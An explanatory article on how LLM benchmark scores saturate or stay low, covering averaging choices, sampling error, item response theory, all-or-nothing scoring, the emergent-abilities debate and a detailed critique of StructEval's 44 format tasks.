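# Saturated and persistently hard tasks in benchmarks for large language models

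## Benchmarks, subtasks and what saturation means

A benchmark for large language models (the AI programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) is a fixed set of problems and a rule for marking the answers. Developers run each new model on the same problems as its predecessors and publish the percentage of correct answers. Many well-known benchmarks combine quite different problems. Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to professional law, but people usually quote a single percentage for the whole benchmark.

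Scores can vary widely across a benchmark's tasks. *StructEval* (Jiang, Yang et al., 2025) reported that every model tested scored above 0.95 out of 1 on some of its 44 tasks and below 0.5 on others. Tasks that every model passes or every model fails do little to show which model is better, and when every model fails, it is often unclear whether the fault lies with the models or with the task.

### From items to an aggregate score

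The smallest unit of a benchmark is the item, a single question or problem scored on its own. For example, one MMLU item gives 0, 3, 12 and 30 as options for the characteristic of the ring 2ℤ, and a model earns the point by answering "A", for 0. A subtask is a group of items of one type with its own reported score. The scoring rule turns each response into a number. For multiple choice, it only compares the model's letter with the correct one. For a computer program, it may be a set of tests that the code must pass, and for a drawing, it may be the verdict of a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. The benchmark's makers combine item or subtask scores into a single number, the aggregate score.

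Here is an invented benchmark with 100 items in three subtasks, and the results of two models.

| | Items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | 60 | 57 right (95%) | 54 right (90%) |
| Sums | 30 | 27 right (90%) | 27 right (90%) |
| Diagrams drawn in code | 10 | 2 right (20%) | 4 right (40%) |
| Average over items | 100 | 86% | 85% |
| Average over subtasks | | 68.3% | 73.3% |

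If all items count equally, A wins by one point. If the makers instead average the three subtask percentages, B wins by five points, although no response has changed. Each item is worth one point in the average over items, but in the average over subtasks, a capital city is worth about 0.6 points and a diagram 3.3. B therefore gains more from getting two more diagrams right than it loses from getting three fewer capitals right.

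A micro-average is the average over items, and a macro-average is the average over subtasks. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), GLUE and BIG-bench, two older collections of language tasks, use macro-averages. MMLU scores are normally micro-averages. *Groups & Benchmarks*, a manual page for the common testing program lm-evaluation-harness, gives micro-averaging as the default and MMLU as the example.

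An average over all MMLU items gives law a lot of weight. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 13,232 MMLU items in 56 subjects. Professional law has 1,534 of these items and college physics has 91, so professional law counts about 17 times as much as college physics in the average. This ratio doesn't reflect how often users ask about either subject. Difficulty also varies by subject. On every marketing item, more than half of the 4,272 models in the data (mostly community-made variants of a few open models) gave the right answer, while on most abstract algebra items fewer than half did.

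The choice of average does not always matter. In *TaxoBench* (2026), which tests how well AI research agents find relevant papers, switching from one average to the other moved the seven agents' scores by 0.5 to 1.7 points and did not change their ranking. Some testers set the weights by hand instead. Version 5.0 of the index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives a set of 91 office tasks and a set of 3,000 factual questions 15 percent of the total each.

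*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) points out that a simple average, though it weights tasks equally, implicitly favours those with more headroom. Perfect marks on capital cities would add only 1.7 points to model A's average over subtasks, compared with 26.7 for perfect marks on diagrams. A subtask on which every model gets nearly full marks raises all the totals but has little effect on the ranking.

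### Saturated, stagnant, persistently hard

The practical floor and ceiling of a benchmark's scores can differ from 0 and 100 percent. Random guessing earns about 25 percent on four-option questions. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, note that it earns 50 percent when there are two equally common answers. The ceiling is the highest score that the items and the scoring rule allow. It is often below 100 percent because test sets contain mislabelled items, on which a correct answer is marked wrong.

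A task is saturated when the best models score near the ceiling and their scores no longer distinguish them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) require both conditions in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. In test design, such a task is said to have lost its discrimination, which is how well an item or subtask separates stronger models from weaker ones. When the best models are indistinguishable but well short of the ceiling, the task is stagnant. The capital cities questions in the invented benchmark look saturated. A leads by three questions out of 60 there, which chance could easily produce. The diagram questions look stagnant, since a gap of two questions out of ten is no more reliable.

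A task is persistently hard if every model tested on it scores low and new models keep scoring low. Such a task may also be stagnant, but it need not be. If one model solves 4 percent of a large set of items and another solves 19 percent, the set still separates them clearly, even though both scores are low.

One table of scores cannot show that a task is persistently hard, because that requires results over time. Even a long record of flat scores leaves some doubt, since Ott and colleagues found benchmarks on which the best result barely changed for a long time and then jumped. They also warn that progress may stop only because researchers lost interest in the benchmark.

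### Four criteria for saturation

People often treat a benchmark as finished once models score 90 percent. The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), for example, contrasts MMLU, where models had passed 90 percent, with the much harder *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), where the leading models of the time scored below 10 percent. Past results give this threshold some support. In Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), Vanessa Parli, who helps to lead the university's annual AI Index, said that most benchmarks were getting stuck at "80-90% accuracy". On ImageNet, an image recognition test, the best system reached 91 percent in 2021 and improved by a tenth of a percentage point the next year.

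The 90 percent threshold for saturation is a convention with no mathematical basis. On a two-option test, a model that can answer 80 percent of the questions and picks at random on the rest will score about 90 percent. On a four-option test, it would have to answer about 87 percent without guessing to get the same score. If 8 percent of the items have a wrong answer key, the ceiling is 92 percent and a score of 90 is nearly perfect.

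The same model can also score above or below a saturation threshold depending on the test protocol, so the threshold means little unless the protocol is known. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, note that Google reported 90.04 percent on MMLU for Gemini Ultra using an elaborate prompting method. With the usual prompt, which puts five solved examples before the question, the figure was 83.7 percent. When Mai and Liang reran other developers' models with standard prompts, their results differed from the published ones by up to five points. They also mention a leaderboard whose "MMLU" score covers only five of the 57 subjects.

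Another old criterion for saturation is human-level performance. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) built *SuperGLUE*, a harder successor to GLUE, because models had overtaken non-expert humans on GLUE in little more than a year. Human baselines also help in judging low scores. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends them for deciding whether 10 percent is a strong or a poor result. They are less useful as a test of saturation. The comparison depends heavily on which humans took the test and how hard they tried, and Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, question the "superhuman" claims that rest on it. Akhtar and colleagues add that good baselines are often missing, and that models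 which have all overtaken people may still differ measurably from one another.

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) uses a lower bar, counting a benchmark as saturated once any model has reached 80 percent. Of 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to evaluate their own models, 27 met this threshold and 25 did not. The rule's main attraction is that it is easy to apply to published figures. But it depends on a single best score, so a benchmark on which one model gets 82 percent and its closest rival 60 would count as saturated even though it clearly separates the two. A benchmark that has not reached the threshold is not necessarily persistently hard either, since 23 of the 25 were from 2024 or 2025 and had not been around for long.

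Loss of statistical separation between models is the criterion closest to a benchmark's purpose. The Network's guide defines a test as saturated when performance on it no longer usefully differentiates the high-scoring models. Akhtar and colleagues measure this with a saturation index, which compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the gap that a limited number of items could produce by chance. The criterion doesn't depend on a fixed percentage, and it also works for single subtasks. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) analysed 15 models on MMLU and found one subject in which all 15 were statistically interchangeable, while in macroeconomics they fell into several distinct groups.

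This criterion also has weaknesses. A subtask with few items can fail to separate models at any score because the measurement is coarse. The index also uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling, so models clustered tightly at 40 percent can look as saturated as models clustered at 97 percent. Akhtar and colleagues concede that saturation and stagnation are hard to tell apart in practice. Most published results also lack the figures the criterion requires. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16 percent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

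The criteria can give different results for the same test. On the Visual Question Answering Challenge, where models answer questions about images, Stanford HAI reported a score of 84.3 percent for the best model of 2022 and a human baseline of about 80 percent. The test was saturated by the human-level criterion and the 80 percent rule, but not by the 90 percent convention. The top score alone does not show whether the leading models were still distinguishable.

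### Why every model may fail, or pass

None of these criteria shows why models get a particular score. If new models keep failing on most of the ten diagrams, the obvious explanation is that they still lack an ability, such as planning a layout in code. In that case, the low score is sound evidence about the models, and it should rise on simpler diagrams.

The item itself may be defective. Its instructions may leave out something essential, or the reference drawing may have five boxes where the text calls for four. A label error is a wrong, ambiguous or missing reference answer that causes correct responses to be marked wrong. A better model scores lower on such an item because it gives the correct answer more reliably.

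A scoring rule can also reject correct responses to a sound item. Akhtar and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real software projects, where OpenAI found that the tests for many of the frequently failed problems reject working solutions. Automatic marking of images can have a similar flaw. Human reviewers judged about 11 percent of a sample of StructEval's marking questions unfair, typically because the rendered image did not contain the answer. Milder cases need only a small repair. Mai and Liang found that Claude 3 answered MMLU questions in whole sentences when their scoring rule required a single letter, so they had to add an instruction to get the letter.

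If a benchmark is a valid test of some skill and all the best models score near its ceiling, then they have mastered that skill, and saturation is a sign of success. Akhtar and colleagues state explicitly that saturation is not bad in itself.

The rival explanation is familiarity with the test. The most direct form is contamination, where test items or near copies of them appear in a model's training data. Models can also become familiar with a test without any leak, when developers tune successive models against the same format or when models pick up cues peculiar to one dataset. One way to look for familiarity is a perturbation, a small change to an item that should not make it harder for anyone who has the skill. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that a search for leaked questions flagged 13.8 percent of MMLU questions, and that changing the surface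 form of questions lowered the accuracy of six models by 7.0 points on average. These results suggest that familiarity raises scores, though a reworded question may also be slightly harder. Deveci and Ataman think it is generally unknown whether capability or contamination drives saturation.

All five causes affect individual items, so one subtask can contain several of them. Suppose that three of the ten diagrams have a wrong reference drawing and that the scoring rule rejects every correct response to two others. Correct answers can then earn at most 50 percent. Model B, which scored 40 percent, has solved four of the five diagrams on which a correct answer could earn a point.

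## The arithmetic of scores near the ceiling

### Dilution

Suppose a benchmark has 20 equally weighted subtasks, and two models both score 98 percent on 15 of them. On each of the other five, the first model scores 60 percent and the second scores 40. Their aggregate scores are then 88.5 and 83.5 percent. The 20-point gap on those five subtasks shrinks to 5 points in the average because they carry only a quarter of the weight.

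In general, the gap in the average is the gap on the unsaturated subtasks multiplied by their share of the weight. That share can be much smaller in an average over items. If the five hard subtasks contain 5 percent of the items, the 20-point gap on them becomes a 1-point gap in the average.

A small gap in the average also doesn't reveal how much two models differ on each subtask. On this benchmark, a 1-point lead in the average could come from a 4-point lead on each of the five hard subtasks, or from a 30-point lead on one of them and a 10-point deficit on another. Akhtar and colleagues warn that single accuracy figures can hide such variation across subskills.

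### Sampling noise

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible items. The quantity of interest is a model's score on the whole pool, and its score on the sample will miss that by some amount. The standard error (SE) is the typical size of the miss. For items marked simply right or wrong, the formula is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

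where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of items. A score of 95 percent on 50 items has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05/50), or about 3.1 points. If two models both score around 95 percent, the standard error of the difference between them is √2 times as large, or 4.4 points. By the usual convention, a difference counts as statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which here is about 8.5 points.

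No model can beat a score of 95 percent by 8.5 points, since a perfect score is only 5 points higher. A weaker model has to trail by more than 8.5 points to be distinguishable, because the standard error grows as scores fall further below the ceiling. The gap it needs is about 12 points, which puts it at about 83 percent.

In absolute terms, the standard error of a score shrinks near the ceiling. On 50 items, it is 7.1 points at a score of 50 percent and 3.1 points at 95 percent. But the room for improvement shrinks faster, from 50 points to 5, so the standard error rises from 14 percent of the remaining room to 62 percent.

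The formula also shows that dilution shrinks a gap more than it makes the gap harder to detect. With 50 items in every subtask, the 20-point gap on the five hard subtasks is 4.6 times its standard error. Averaging in 15 nearly constant scores cuts the gap to 5 points but shrinks the standard error almost as much, so the gap is still 4.1 times its standard error.

On small subtasks the formula becomes unreliable. For a score of 95 percent on 50 items, it gives a 95 percent interval of 89 to 101 percent, and for a perfect score it gives an interval of zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small test results with known true accuracies to see how often such intervals contained the true accuracy. With 100 items, the nominal 95 percent intervals contained it 92.5 percent of the time, and with fewer items they contained it less often.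 Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, either of which takes a line or two of code. By either method, a perfect score on 50 items is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 93 percent.

They accept that the ordinary formula works well with thousands of items, but they argue that a large benchmark's total item count can't be used to calculate error bars for its subtasks, because items from different subtasks do not come from the same pool. Each subtask needs its own error bar, based on its own number of items.

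Standard errors are larger still when test items are related. A reading test may ask a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will miss several of them. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a test of this kind, was about three times as large once he allowed for the grouping. It was almost twice as large on MGSM, which has the same school mathematics problems in many languages. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing from the same year found that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 percent too small.

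Some of the noise comes from the model and not from the choice of items. Models usually pick their words partly at random, and *evalci* (2026), which describes a program for comparing test results, notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Asking each question several times reduces this noise, but not the noise that comes from having a limited number of items. In an example of Miller's with 198 items, going from one answer per item to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

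Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with more items tend to score as less saturated on their index, so they recommend larger test sets. Part of this link comes from the index itself, because its allowance for chance shrinks as the test grows. They soften the effect by using the square root of the number of items, so 10,000 items count as 100.

### Partial credit and paired comparison

With partial credit, a model that fills in 19 of a record's 20 fields correctly earns 0.95 instead of 0. The right-or-wrong formula then tends to make the error bars too wide, so the standard error should be calculated from the actual spread of the item scores. Miller points out that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the right-or-wrong formula for fractional scores too.

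The difference can be large. Suppose a model fills in 50 such records and gets each field right 97 percent of the time, independently of the others. With partial credit, its expected score is 97 percent, with a standard error of about 0.5 points. If only perfect records count, its expected score is 54 percent, with a standard error of 7 points. The difference is this large only because the mistakes are spread across many records. If the model got each record either entirely right or entirely wrong, the two scoring rules would give the same results.

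A paired comparison uses the difference between two models' scores on each item. Items that both models pass or both fail don't show which model is better, so only the items on which they disagree matter. Pairing removes the noise that comes from some items being harder for all models. In Miller's worked example, where the two models' item scores have a correlation of 0.5, it cuts the variance by a third.

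Near the ceiling, the gain from giving both models the same test can be larger. If two models with true accuracies of 97 and 99 percent take separate tests, each test needs about 765 items to detect the difference four times out of five. If they take the same test, about 385 items are enough in the most favourable case, where the weaker model gets wrong every item that the stronger one does. Miller calculates that a paired comparison needs about 969 items to detect a 3-point gap between models in the middle of the range, where scores vary more.

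Even a paired comparison has little power on a subtask with 50 items. A simple exact test calculates how often fair coin flips would split the models' disagreements at least as unevenly as observed. Under this test, a model that loses no items must win at least six to be distinguishable from another, so a model with a perfect score is distinguishable only from models that score 88 percent or less. Paired comparison also requires the results for every item, which a published table of subtask scores doesn't contain.

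### Error ratios and compounding

A model that scores 97 percent makes three times as many errors as one that scores 99 percent. Between models at 50 and 52 percent, also two points apart, error rates differ by only 4 percent. The odds of a correct answer, meaning correct answers per wrong one, roughly triple between 97 and 99 percent, from about 32 to 1 to 99 to 1. A model at 50 percent would have to reach 75 percent to triple its odds.

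Error ratios are easily distorted, though. On a 50-item test, accuracies of 97 and 99 percent mean an average of 1.5 and 0.5 errors, so one lucky answer can greatly change the ratio. Label errors can also distort it, since they can make up most of the errors counted near the ceiling.

Small error rates matter most when a job has many steps and every step has to succeed. If the steps are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all N of them succeed with probability p^N:

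| Success rate per step | All 20 steps succeed | All 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 97% | 54% | 5% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Two models that score 99 and 99.9 percent on a subtask would be hard to tell apart on any ordinary test. But on a job that requires 100 such steps, each independent of the others, the first model would succeed about 37 percent of the time and the second about 90 percent.

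Independence is a strong assumption, and the result can be higher or lower without it. Suppose the success rate per step is 99.9 percent on half of all jobs and 98.1 percent on the other half. The average is still 99 percent, but the model now completes 53 percent of 100-step jobs instead of 37, because it finishes about 90 percent of the easier ones. If the rate is 99 percent on every job but the model corrects half of its errors, it completes 61 percent. If its accuracy instead falls steadily from 99 percent at the first step to 97 percent at the last, it completes 13 percent.

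Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) tests whether AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many actions, fail at a constant rate during a task. If they do, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord found that this fitted the available data reasonably well, though he offered it as a baseline, not an exact law. A constant rate also implies that tasks an agent completes 80 percent of the time are about 3.1 times shorter than those it completes half the time, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the source of his data, reports that they are 4 to 6 times shorter.

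One possible reason is that agents fail less often per minute once they are well into a task, and Ord has since moved to this view. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that curves of success against task length cannot establish this, because a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. Repeated runs are more informative. Zhao cites a finding that in 83 percent of cases, an agent's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60 percent expected if attempts were independent. Agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly, so a single failure rate per model is too simple.

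*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) looked at what happens after a mistake, using an AI model to review 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error came at a median of 18 percent of the way through the run. In 72 percent of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, but in 88 percent of those runs no agent acted on it. This suggests that missed chances to recover are common in failed runs. It does not show how often agents recover overall, because the sample excludes successful runs.

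### Item response theory

The standard error formula treats all items alike. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, instead estimates a difficulty and a discrimination for each item. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use the two-parameter logistic model, in which the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the language model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is the item's discrimination. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50 percent. As ability rises past that point, P climbs towards 100 percent, faster on items with a larger a.

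The Fisher information of an item measures how much one response to it narrows down the estimate of θ. For this model it is

I = a²P(1 − P)

which reaches its maximum, a²/4, when P is 50 percent. At 95 percent, P(1 − P) is 0.0475, or 19 percent of the maximum of 0.25. At 99 percent it is about 4 percent of the maximum. Information adds up across items, so 50 items that a model passes 95 percent of the time are worth about as much as 9.5 items of equal discrimination that it passes half the time.

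The function is symmetric, so an item that a model passes 5 percent of the time carries 19 percent of the maximum, the same as an item it passes 95 percent of the time. A very hard subtask can therefore be as uninformative about today's models as a saturated one, but the hard subtask becomes more informative as models improve.

Hofmann and colleagues used this to choose items separately for each model. They estimated the item parameters from the results of 102 language models. They then tested versions of six other models saved at successive points in training, always picking the item that was most informative at the model's current estimated ability. On MMLU, this gave steadier and more valid results than random selection with fifty times as many items. They also checked whether later versions scored higher, as they should on an unsaturated test. With ten items per benchmark, the correlation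 between training order and score was 0.76, compared with 0.48 for an earlier selection method.

These were mostly fairly small models in the middle of training, and the benchmarks still contained plenty of suitable items for them. Selecting items can't add information that the items lack. If the best models pass every item in a subtask at least 95 percent of the time, each selected item will provide at most 19 percent of the maximum information about those models.

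An item's information also depends on the square of its discrimination, *a*, so a hard item isn't necessarily useful. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found that the MMLU subjects with the highest average discrimination were high school government and politics, miscellaneous, and high school psychology. College mathematics, abstract algebra and high school mathematics had the lowest, even though they were relatively hard. Low discrimination can also indicate a faulty item, and Hofmann and colleagues found that many of their low-discrimination items had wrong labels.

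In the two-parameter model, as *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out, a language model with higher ability must have a higher chance of success on every item. The two-parameter model therefore cannot represent the invented benchmark above, where model A was better at capital cities and model B at diagrams, because a single ability number would rank one of them as better at both.

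### All-or-nothing scoring

A scoring rule can also make a task look much harder than its parts. A rule might give a point for the 20-field record only if every field is right. If errors are independent, a model that gets each field right 97 percent of the time then scores 54 percent, and one that gets each field right 90 percent of the time scores 12 percent. In a table of subtask scores, a task with a score of 12 percent would look like one that the model cannot do.

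With an accuracy of 97 percent per field, the model can score anywhere from 40 to 97 percent, depending on how the errors are distributed across records. There are 0.6 wrong fields per record on average. If no record has more than one wrong field, 60 percent of the records contain an error and the model scores 40 percent. If all the errors fall in a few completely wrong records, it scores 97 percent.

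Whether all-or-nothing scoring or partial credit is better depends on the use. A configuration file with one wrong field may fail to load, in which case only a perfect file is useful. Partial credit suits drafts that a person will correct, because one wrong field is easier to fix than twenty. An all-or-nothing score doesn't show how close the failures were. It can also change quickly. For records with 20 fields and independent errors, improving accuracy per field from 90 to 99 percent raises the share of perfect records from 12 to 82 percent.

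### Apparent jumps in ability

This effect is central to a dispute about emergent abilities, which smaller models seem to lack and larger ones suddenly have. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives three-digit addition as a striking example. A model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got 1 percent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent and one with 175 billion got 80 percent.

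If a correct answer requires getting three digits right independently, these scores correspond to about 22, 43 and 93 percent accuracy per digit. For each doubling in model size, accuracy per digit rose by about 19 points between the first two models and 13 between the last two, so the gains were shrinking. Progress appears to accelerate when measured by the share of correct sums, which rose by about 6 points per doubling and then by 19.

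Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported jumps arise in this way. They rescored the outputs of four GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition problems by token edit distance, which counts the tokens (word fragments or digits) one would have to add, delete or change to reach the right answer. On longer answers, accuracy had jumped with model size, but edit distance improved smoothly. When they tested the models on enough additional problems, even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^N predicts.

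Schaeffer and colleagues then found that more than 92 percent of the abilities others had labelled as emergent on BIG-bench appeared under two scoring rules, exact string match and a multiple-choice rule that gives a point only if the correct option has the highest probability. Both rules can hide gradual progress. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates the second rule with an underlying score that rises steadily with model size but becomes a jump from 0 to 1 when a pass mark is applied. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced "emergent" abilities in image models by choosing a suitably harsh metric.

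They admit that the independence assumption is false and matches the data only approximately. They also say that language models may have real emergent abilities, but claim that some reported ones come from the choice of metric.

Some replies criticise the substitute metric, edit distance. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where a model that answers 2724 is one edit away from the correct answer but off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that edit distance correlates poorly with exact match on a word unscrambling task, so smooth progress on one is little help in predicting the other. These are good reasons not to treat edit distance as a measure of arithmetic skill, but they do not refute the finding that accuracy on long answers falls roughly as the formula predicts.

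In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for jumps that survive a change of metric. They trained more than 30 models and compared their test scores with their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On MMLU and three other tests, models stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold remained on MMLU when the researchers instead measured the probability that a model gave to the correct option, which is strong evidence that the threshold on that test was not purely an effect of the metric. But after the threshold, scores climbed gradually rather than jumping.

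*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers an explanation that partly supports both sides. It reports training the same small models many times from different random starting points. Near the size at which an ability appears, the runs split into a cluster of failures and a cluster of successes, even under a continuous metric. Berti and colleagues explain that the chance of landing in the successful cluster rises smoothly with size. A curve with only one run per size can therefore show a jump where an average over many runs would show a slope.

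Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. The study used two sets of public results for finished models, one covering 1,186 models and the other 4,569, and it suggests that change is gradual. However, pooling so many models could hide jumps that occur at different sizes in different model families, so the study doesn't rule out jumps within a single family.

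## StructEval's 44 format tasks, examined one by one

StructEval tests whether language models can write data, documents and diagrams in formats that other software can read. Jiang and colleagues published every model's score on each of the 44 tasks, and these scores show that some of their general statements about easy and hard tasks are wrong. The patterns of scores on several tasks are also easier to explain by the marking than by the models' abilities.

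### Design and scoring

The benchmark has 2,035 items and covers 18 formats. Five are text formats for data: JSON, YAML, TOML and XML, which can nest records inside other records, and CSV, which stores a flat table. The other 13 produce visual output, such as a web page (HTML, or the frameworks React, Vue and Angular), a typeset document (LaTeX, Typst), a diagram (Mermaid, TikZ) or a chart (Matplotlib, Vega). In the 18 generation tasks, the model writes the output from an English description, and in the 26 conversion tasks, it translates a file from one format into another.

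Most tasks have 50 items, but Matplotlib to TikZ has 100 and React to Angular has only five. Jiang and colleagues tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025. Six were commercial, including GPT-4o, o1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and six were open models with at most about 8 billion parameters.

There are two scoring formulas:

text formats: score = 0.2 × syntax + 0.8 × keywords

visual formats: score = 0.2 × syntax + 0.1 × keywords + 0.7 × visual questions

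The syntax score is 1 if a standard program can read the output or turn it into an image, and 0 if it can't. In text tasks, the keyword score is the share of expected fields that the scoring program finds in the right place. In visual tasks, it is the share of expected words that occur anywhere in the code. For the visual questions, GPT-4.1-mini checks the finished image against a list of questions and answers. GPT-4.1-mini is also one of the 12 models tested.

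In one sample item, the model has to describe a fictional scientific article in JSON, with a title, exactly two authors, a whole number as the year of publication and a list of keywords. The scoring program looks for five things: the title, the first author's name, the second author's affiliation, the year and a third keyword. The instructions never ask for three keywords, so a model that lists two has followed them but scores only 0.2 + 0.8 × 4/5, or 84 percent. A model can also score 100 percent while listing five authors and giving a word instead of a number for the year, because the checks don't cover the number of authors or the value of the year.

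The sample item for HTML has a problem too. One of its four visual questions asks for the class of a table's second row, but a class is a label in the code that doesn't appear in the image. This is typical of the roughly 11 percent of sampled questions that human reviewers judged unfair. In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues also report that the automatic judge was right on about 98 percent of the fair questions in that sample and 14 percent of the unfair ones. Its wrong verdicts on unfair questions made up about a tenth of the sample. If all of these counted against the model, the average ceiling on visual tasks would be about 93 percent. The ceiling must vary by task, though, since seven models score about 99 on text to HTML.

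The aggregate score is the average of four category averages: text generation, text conversion, visual generation and visual conversion. Text generation has five tasks, so each counts for 5 percent of the aggregate, compared with about 2 percent for every other task. One React to Angular item counts as much as 20 Matplotlib to TikZ items. GPT-4o has the highest aggregate score, 76.0, and o1-mini has 75.6. In a plain average over the 44 tasks, o1-mini would lead by 73.6 to 73.2.

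### The lists of saturated and hard tasks

Jiang and colleagues say in their introduction that all models score above 95 on text to Markdown and text to HTML. In their tables, however, no model reaches 95 on text to Markdown, where GPT-4o-mini scores highest with 94.4. On text to HTML, nine of the 12 models exceed 95, but Llama 3 8B scores 72.5. No task has all 12 models scoring above 75.

The results section makes a more careful and more accurate claim. It says nine tasks "appear to be saturated" because most models exceed 90 percent on them: generating JSON, HTML, CSV, Markdown and YAML from text, and converting YAML to JSON, TOML to JSON, React to HTML and Markdown to HTML. Seven of the nine meet that description. The exceptions are text to JSON, where only six of the 12 models exceed 90 percent, and text to YAML, where only five do. Five other tasks would qualify: JSON to CSV, JSON to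 YAML, XML to CSV, YAML to CSV and TOML to YAML.

Text to Markdown may well be saturated even though no model reaches 95. Its seven best models score between 91.8 and 94.4, and unfair visual questions could easily account for most of the missing points.

Jiang and colleagues also list eight tasks on which all models struggle: text to TOML, SVG, Mermaid and Vega, and the conversions YAML to XML, CSV to YAML, Matplotlib to TikZ and Markdown to Angular. Text to TOML doesn't belong there, because it separates strong models from weak ones better than almost any other task. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o and o1-mini score 91.3, 90.2 and 89.4 on it, while the six open models average 8.6. The average over all 12 models is 42, which describes none of them well. The average on the project's web page is 35.8, which doesn't match the table.

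The open models' weakness at writing TOML looks real. Qwen3-4B scores 7.4 when it writes TOML from a description and 96.9 when it converts TOML to JSON, so it can read the format but rarely produces a valid file. The size of this gap also led to a mistake in the paper, which gives 75.78 as the commercial models' average across all text generation tasks. That is their average on TOML alone, and their average across all five tasks is 85.4.

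Three more of the eight listed tasks have best scores above 50: SVG (58.7), Vega (72.2) and CSV to YAML (72.4). Every model scores below 50 on the other four, and also on three unlisted tasks.

| Task | Items | Lowest score | Highest score | On the authors' hard list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSV to XML | 50 | 9.5 | 29.6 | no |
| Markdown to Vue | 25 | 27.3 | 37.6 | no |
| Matplotlib to TikZ | 100 | 8.3 | 42.5 | yes |
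| Text to Mermaid | 50 | 6.0 | 43.5 | yes |
| Text to Typst | 50 | 9.9 | 45.3 | no |
| YAML to XML | 50 | 22.4 | 48.8 | yes |
| Markdown to Angular | 10 | 25.1 | 49.8 | yes |

Jiang and colleagues attribute the low scores to the complex structural or visual reasoning that the hard tasks typically require. They add that commercial models have a larger lead on these tasks, which suggests an advantage in handling complex structures. The lead is 21 points on the eight listed tasks and 12 on the other 36, but much of that difference comes from TOML. Without TOML, the lead on the listed tasks is about 15 points.

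CSV to XML has the lowest top score of any task, but complex reasoning is a strange explanation for that, since the model only has to convert a plain table into one of the oldest data formats in wide use. It is a plausible explanation for a task like Matplotlib to TikZ, where the model has to turn a plotting script into drawing commands.

### Probable ceilings in the XML tasks

Three models tie for the top score on JSON to XML, at 69.76. On YAML to XML, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both score 48.76, and GPT-4.1-mini and o1-mini both score 48.36. Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, are within half a point of them. Each score is an average of partial credit over 50 files, so models that made independent mistakes would rarely tie to two decimal places.

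A likely explanation is that the models convert the files about equally well and all lose the same points because of how the task is marked. Similar ties occur on clearly easy tasks. All six commercial models score 97.36 on TOML to YAML, and six models score 99.78 on XML to CSV. If this explanation is correct, JSON to XML is saturated, because its ceiling is about 70 and the best models have reached it. Under the scoring formula, 69.76 would mean that every file was valid XML and the marking program found 62 percent of the expected fields. The best score on YAML to XML would correspond to 36 percent.

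This could be because XML offers several ways to store the same data. XML has no built-in lists, unlike JSON and YAML, so one can record a planet's moons either as separate elements inside a single "moons" element or by repeating the "moons" element for each moon. A detail such as an ID number can be its own element or an attribute in another element's tag. The scoring program checks for each field at a particular location, which the paper calls a path, so a valid file with a different layout can lose most of its points.

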